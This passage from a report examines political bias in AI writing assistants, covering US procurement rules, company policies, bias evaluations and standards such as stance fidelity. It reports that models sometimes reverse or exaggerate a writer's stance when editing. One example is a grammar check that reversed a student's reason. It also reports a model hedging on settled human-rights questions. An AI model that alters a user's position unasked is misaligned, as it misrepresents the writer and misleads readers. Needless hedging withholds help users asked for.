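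The most detailed terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use. GSA twice changed how strict the terms were and whether they covered writing tools. The first draft was GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the second draft, and a law firm's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, covers the final version.

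| Version | Duty on slant | AI writing tools in office software |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | "Commercial efforts" to ensure a neutral, nonpartisan system | No exclusion |
| June 2026 draft | Must ensure neutrality | Excluded if embedded in common products such as word processors |
| Final clause, effective 19 October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity on factual requests | Covered if the AI is a material feature and handles government data |

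Contractors had objected to the June version. A trade group told GSA that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", especially when another company's model runs inside their product (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause drops most references to the "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The president's order and Vought's memo still bind the agencies, so they have to put the two principles into their contracts some other way.

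GSA therefore brought writing tools back into scope while weakening the rule on slant. The remaining duty applies to prompts that seek "factual information or analysis", so it doesn't cover a request to polish an opinion. Two other terms could matter more. The government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", which would fairly describe an argument that a grammar check added to someone's memo. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the output, whether or not they intended it. Neither term defines bias or provides a way to measure it, so a contractor that doesn't test its editing tool may have nothing to report.

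### Free-speech objections

Senator Edward Markey called the order unconstitutional within days and urged AI companies to resist it. A critic quoted by The American Bazaar complained that the leading labs were "just changing their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment".

The legal argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's control of private speech. The government can choose what it buys, but in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about funding for groups fighting AIDS, that it can't use its money to control what recipients say outside the programme it is paying for. Companies usually train one model for all their customers, so if they change the training to win federal contracts, private users get the changed model too.

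The strength of this objection depends on how companies comply. Vought's memo lists customisable instructions among the controls that agencies can ask about. If a vendor changes only the instructions for its government version, everyone else's assistant stays the same, and the order looks more like an ordinary purchasing requirement. But the order refers to how developers build a model, which suggests that it covers more than those instructions.

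Another objection is that the order itself isn't neutral, because DEI is the only dogma it names. Brookings questions what a ban on such dogmas means in practice. Officials seem to have recognized the problem, since Vought's memo leaves out the DEI example. GSA's March draft restored it, but the June draft removed it again. Vague wording may also lead companies to make their models avoid more topics than the rule requires, because they can't tell what counts as ideological.

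### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, addresses editing more directly than any of these laws. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI says the assistant should not steer users towards an agenda of its own, and counts selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as steering. It also says that when the assistant transforms someone's text, it should change only what the user asked it to.

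Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and the constitution directs Claude not to volunteer opinions on hotly contested issues by default. Anthropic notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. The company also writes that someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want the content changed.

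Models don't always follow such policies. For example, Claude Haiku reversed a student's reason when asked to check grammar. A company has to measure how often this happens before it can claim to follow its policy.

### How the companies test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. Another model scores the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, giving political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side when the question calls for several, and refusing without good reason.

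OpenAI reported that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That percentage is of all answers, including those about recipes and code. If one answer in a hundred was political, the rate among those could be as high as 1%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% would be 250,000 answers.

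The test mostly covers answers to questions, and some of its categories would make little sense for editing. An edited post is written in the user's voice, so a slant that the assistant added wouldn't look like the model's own opinion. And a post in favour of a policy should cover mainly one side. The category for amplifying the user's slant comes closest to the exaggeration that readers noticed in the UK study, but a grader would need the original draft to see whether the assistant had strengthened the slant.

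Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), covers persuasive essays, stories and jokes as well as questions. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for the Democratic approach to healthcare and another to argue for the Republican one. A Claude model grades whether both answers are equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Companies have since replaced most of these models, but Anthropic released the test publicly, so others can repeat it.

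This covers drafting when the user names a side. It can't show which side a model takes when the user names only the topic, which *IssueBench* measures with neutral requests. It also doesn't cover revising, because the user supplies no draft. Results from drafting and answering may not carry over to revising, since the opinions models state when asked only weakly predict their editing bias (a correlation of 0.41).

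Anthropic's paired design could be adapted to editing fairly easily. Suppose testers give an assistant two equally mild drafts about the market square, which readers place at 60 and 40 on the scale from 0 to 100. After editing, readers place them at 72 and 36. The directional bias is the average change, (12 − 4)/2 = 4 points in favour of the plan. The exaggeration is the average movement away from the middle, (12 + 4)/2 = 8 points. Testers need both numbers because an assistant that moved the drafts to 72 and 28 would have no directional bias but would still make both writers seem 12 points more extreme than they are.

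Inline suggestions need a different test, because the user doesn't make a request that testers could pair with its opposite. A company could feed its autocomplete thousands of unfinished sentences, such as "In my view, the death penalty", and count how many continuations support each side. Neither published test does this, although the experiments in which writers' attitudes shifted used inline suggestions.

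## Whether a writing assistant should be neutral

OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all want AI models to treat political views fairly, but for a writing assistant that could mean at least four things:

- **Balanced text:** the text gives the main views on a question comparable space.
- **Equal quality of help:** people on every side get equally good writing when they make the same kind of request.
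- **Stance fidelity:** the text keeps the writer's own position and its strength.
- **No net effect on attitudes:** users' average opinion after writing is the same as if they had written alone.

### One post about nuclear power

Suppose Hanna's region plans to build a nuclear reactor. She drafts a post saying that it will cost too much and that nobody has decided where the waste will go, though she admits that it would cut emissions. On a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for), she would put herself at 35, and so would her readers. She asks an assistant to polish the post, and it could return any of three versions:

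| Polished version | Balanced text | Equal quality of help | Stance fidelity | No net effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the grammar; readers still place her at 35 | No | Yes, if supporters get the same light edit | Yes | Probably close |
| Adds a paragraph on reliable low-carbon power; readers place her at 50 | Yes | Yes, if supporters' posts get objections added | No | Possible, if both sides move equally towards the middle |
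| Drops her remark about emissions; readers place her at 20 | No | Yes, if supporters' posts become equally forceful | No | Possible, if both sides move equally outwards |

No version meets all four standards, because Hanna's post is against the reactor and a balanced post would not be. The standard of equal quality of help permits all three versions, so it is little help in deciding how the assistant should handle any one post. The standard of no net effect is also incomplete, because it lets both sides become more extreme as long as the average stays the same.

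Preserving a writer's stance can also conflict with leaving her attitudes unchanged. Even a faithful edit may make Hanna more convinced, because she sees her own reasons put well. To prevent that, the assistant would have to deliberately make her post worse.

Fidelity also conflicts with equal help, though less obviously. In the UK study by Röttger and colleagues, AI raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident (the 10th percentile), but by only 2.6 points for those whose paragraphs already seemed confident (the 90th percentile). Part of this gap may be regression to the mean, since some paragraphs score low partly because they happened to get harsh readers. If Hanna sounds hesitant because she is hesitant, removing the hesitation misrepresents her, even though bringing weak writers up to the standard of strong ones sounds fair.

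Existing models can fail on both fidelity and equal treatment. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, nine models turned single-sentence arguments into posts. The researchers' classifiers scored 9% to 29% of the posts based on arguments against nuclear energy as supporting it, but only 0.2% to 1.9% of the posts based on arguments in favour as opposing it. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the most recent of the nine, the figures were 10.8% and 1.6%.

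The classifiers correctly labeled 92% of the human-written sentences on this topic and had no neutral category, so some of these "reversals" may be errors or balanced posts. But the errors would have to run very heavily in one direction to produce the whole gap. The task was also to draft from one sentence, which gives a model more freedom than polishing Hanna's post would.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

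In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no AI system can be fully neutral. Moderate views are also a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Even a model that was neutral on average would sometimes produce slanted answers, because its output is partly random.

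These arguments are strongest against balanced text, because someone has to choose its midpoint. They matter less for stance fidelity, where the reference point is the writer's own position. An editor can notice that Hanna's remark about emissions has disappeared without knowing what a neutral view of nuclear power would be.

The claim about silence also depends on the situation. If 70 of 100 posts on Hanna's forum support the reactor and an assistant makes every post balanced, opponents' arguments go from 30% of the space to 50%, which helps the smaller side. But if the government has already approved the reactor, opponents need to create pressure, and balanced posts create very little.

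Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and describe eight ways to approximate it. Three of these resemble the standards above:

- "Reasonable pluralism" presents all reasonable viewpoints, much like balanced text. Its drawbacks include long answers and false balance.
- "Uniform neutrality" treats comparable requests alike whoever makes them, which is close to equal quality of help. It limits personalisation.
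- "Reflective neutrality" mirrors the user's own bias. This resembles stance fidelity, but a system that mirrors people in everything it tells them can reinforce their biases. Stance fidelity applies only to the text they asked for help with.

The other five approaches are refusing to answer, avoiding the question, labelling biased answers, documenting a system's biases, and having many AI systems with different leanings. The last would give users a real choice only if the systems differed and users knew how they differed.

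Fisher and colleagues also tested how four models answered political questions. On opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and its labels agreed with human checks 75% of the time. The result may not apply to writing, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini took one side by default on more than half of the issues in IssueBench.

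According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the political philosopher John Rawls held that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect can't all be achieved together. He thought neutrality of effect, which would require no net effect, was "undoubtedly impossible" because institutions inevitably influence which ways of life flourish. Rawls was writing about the state, and nobody can observe the same country without institutions. Researchers can, however, estimate a writing assistant's effect on a particular issue by comparing people who write with it to people who write alone. A developer could try to keep that effect small on the issues it tests, but couldn't promise zero effect on every issue.

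### Three kinds of pluralism

Research on pluralistic alignment aims to make AI serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three versions. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model reflects whatever perspective it is asked to take. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

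Steerable pluralism fits Hanna's request best, and Sorensen and colleagues name writing assistance as one of its uses. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steerable pluralism. But the assistant has to steer towards a specific perspective. If it steers towards "opponents of nuclear power", Hanna may get the standard opponent's post, without her point about emissions. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can lose the nuance in people's views in this way.

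The other two versions suit people who ask for an essay without giving a view. An Overton-pluralistic assistant would cover both sides in each essay. Earlier systems did this by having one model summarise the output of several others, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to do it directly.

If 40% of the public opposed a reactor, a distributionally pluralistic assistant would argue against it in 40% of essays on the subject. The essays as a whole would then match public opinion, but each user would get an opinion chosen at random, which is hard to defend to a student who wanted help thinking. The developer would also have to choose which population to match, and people living near the reactor may well disagree with the rest of the country.

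### Influence without a manipulator

People usually call influence manipulative when someone is trying to manipulate them. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden and that its defining feature is carelessness. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a Cardiff University blog post on this "indifference view", explains that influence can count as manipulative because of the function it serves, even if no one intended the outcome. On this view, influence is manipulative if it takes its form merely because that form works on people, rather than to show them reasons.

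Autocomplete can fit this description. A company that tunes suggestions only for acceptance selects for whatever people accept, whether or not it helps them judge the reactor. A suggestion may still contain a good argument, but on Klenk's view that isn't enough, since the argument is there only because it raises the acceptance rate.

The account may count too much as manipulation, since companies also choose fonts and headlines because they work. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* concedes that not everything in the vast area between persuasion and coercion is manipulation. Still, the account is useful for judging unintended slant. Under it, a developer who never checks for slant can't defend itself by saying that it meant no harm, while one who measures the slant and tries to reduce it is no longer indifferent, even if some slant remains.

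In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein point out that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so its layout will influence people whatever the manager wants. They consider nudges acceptable if people can easily avoid them, and a writer can easily avoid an AI suggestion by pressing another key.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that a nudge can leave people's options intact and still reduce their control over their own deliberation. That objection seems to fit autocomplete better than it fits the arrangement of food in a cafeteria. A writer who can reject every suggestion still can't choose which considerations the suggestions bring to mind while she is deciding what to write.

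### Does every suggestion take a side?

Bhat and colleagues note that any assistant has to choose which framings, examples or arguments to present. They compare this with agenda-setting, the idea that the press has more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they conclude. In their data, people who wrote with either of the two slanted assistants covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

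Every suggestion selects something, but some selections matter more than others. If Hanna has typed "nobody has decided where the waste", completing it with "will go" adds no new argument, whereas completing "I think the reactor" with "will create jobs" does. A suggested topic doesn't always favour one side either, since both the favourable and the critical assistant in Bhat's data suggested writing about friends and family. Autocomplete can also offer nothing, unlike a cafeteria manager.

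### Can neutrality weaken a writer's view?

A writing assistant that defaults to balance can replace a user's opinion with a survey of opinions, which may be one reason why heavy chatbot users in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues wrote more neutral essays. If many people with clear positions write publicly that both sides have a point, readers lose information about what the public thinks.

An assistant could reserve balance for requests in which the writer gives no position. Hanna has said she opposes the reactor, so an assistant that adds the case for it isn't doing the job she requested. Copy editors already work this way. Their norm, as Abdulhai and colleagues point out, is to make small, targeted changes that keep the author's voice.

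This reply doesn't settle what the assistant should do when someone types only "write a post about the reactor". It could ask for their view, but some people won't have one and may invent one to get past the question. For them, a balanced draft is probably the better starting point, as long as the assistant says it can also argue for a side.

### Should an assistant polish a false claim?

Suppose Hanna's draft also claims that nuclear plants cause as much carbon pollution as coal plants. This is false by a wide margin, even counting construction and fuel. A faithful edit would make the claim easier to read and perhaps more convincing. Correcting it without telling her would remove one of her reasons.

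The assistant can avoid both by leaving the claim in the text and flagging it in a separate note. Hanna then knows the claim is wrong and can decide what to post. This works only if the assistant gets its facts right and checks supporters' claims just as strictly. One side may still get more flags because it makes more mistakes. For dangerous falsehoods, such as fake instructions for taking a medicine, a note is too weak and refusing makes more sense.

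A faithful assistant might also entrench Hanna's opinions, since it never challenges her or gives her a reason to reconsider. But she would encounter no more opposing arguments if she wrote alone. The worry is more serious for a chatbot that she also relies on for news and advice, because reflecting her views back would limit what she hears.

### Where balance should stop

Few people want a writing assistant to present both sides on whether the Holocaust happened, so designing one to produce balanced text requires a rule for deciding which questions are open to debate.

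Sorensen and colleagues call an answer "correct" if someone can verify it conclusively or the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. They call it "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. By this definition, a false answer can count as reasonable if enough people believe it. Sorensen and colleagues allow for further restrictions on what counts as reasonable and suggest stating how much support each answer has, but they acknowledge that models in 2024 struggled to do this.

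It helps to apply the rule to individual claims. How much carbon a reactor emits is a factual question with a well-established answer. Whether lower emissions are worth the cost and the waste depends on values, and Hanna's neighbours can reasonably disagree. A balanced post would state the emissions plainly and give both views on the trade-off.

Widely shared values are a harder case. Fisher and colleagues thought that their test questions based on the UN Declaration of Human Rights called for direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. This looks like excessive caution to anyone who considers these rights settled, but no measurement can establish whether they are settled.

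### What a writer's consent can justify

Writers in the UK study often preferred AI versions of their text that had effects they objected to. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of consent, so objecting to what an assistant does to people's text may be less patronising than it seems, even when they like the result.

Some people want to sound more forceful than they feel. An advocate or campaigner may have good reasons to, and an assistant that refused to help would override a legitimate choice. An assistant should therefore preserve the writer's stance by default, but change it when the writer clearly asks, as in "make this more forceful." A request to "polish this" doesn't clearly ask for a change in stance.

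A writer's consent doesn't settle everything, because it doesn't cover readers. Röttger and colleagues argue that if writers object to the distortions, the problem is their loss of control, but if they welcome them, the concern is collective. For example, a town forum where everyone knowingly chose the stronger version of their view would still give readers a false picture of residents' opinions.

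### Four changes to the interface

Developers could build these standards into the product in several ways.

| Design | Standard it mainly serves | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the writer's view first | Stance fidelity | The assistant may exaggerate the stated view |
| Offer suggestions from opposing sides | Balanced text | More interruptions, and false balance on settled facts |
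| Show how an edit changes the stance | Stance fidelity | A faulty estimate would mislead the writer |
| Switch off completions on contested issues | No net effect on attitudes | Someone has to decide what is contested |

There is some indirect evidence on **asking first**, and it isn't very encouraging. The models in the UK study had the most room to distort when they were given only a rating, so it would be better for Hanna to write a few sentences before the assistant offers anything.

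Even that may not protect her own attitude. In Glickman and Sharot's face-judging experiment, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Someone with a settled opinion about nuclear power would probably change it less often. But in the second of the 2026 autocomplete experiments, people who had stated their policy views weeks earlier still moved towards the assistant's side. That assistant didn't use their earlier answers, so the experiment didn't test one that adapts to the writer.

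**Opposing suggestions** would show Hanna one point for the reactor and one against it. Bhat and colleagues recommend offering alternatives because a single polished completion can feel like the default, but they did not test this. Writers in the 2023 experiment used more of the assistant's text when it matched their view, so Hanna would probably accept the point against the reactor and only read the one for it. Her post could then stay true to her view while she considers more ideas. She would also have twice as much to read in a format that already interrupts people's thinking, which is another reason to put new ideas in a sidebar.

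An assistant could **show the change in stance**, telling Hanna that readers are likely to place her draft at 35 and the edited version at 20. Bhat and colleagues propose related interface cues, again without testing them, that show how each suggestion would change the surrounding text. Much of the technology exists, since the reward models that Röttger and colleagues used to pick less exaggerated paragraphs predict how extreme a text will seem.

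This would be more specific than the general warnings that made no detectable difference in the UK study, but the estimate would have to be based on ratings from real readers on both sides of an issue. If it scored plain wording as strong opinion, it would push people to write vaguely.

**Switching off completions** has the most direct evidence, because experiments on slanted autocomplete include people who write without it. In the second 2026 experiment, those people's attitudes did not change, so removing a strongly slanted assistant does help. If a default assistant leans only slightly, the benefit could be too small to notice.

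The switch would also need to work before the first suggestion appears, when the software may have only a few words to guess the topic from. A list of contested issues could also introduce bias, because, as Fisher and colleagues note, refusing to help only one side makes the whole system biased. People who struggle to write would lose help on the subjects where being heard matters most, unless spelling and grammar correction stayed on. Some of them would paste their draft into a chatbot instead, which may change more of it than autocomplete would have.
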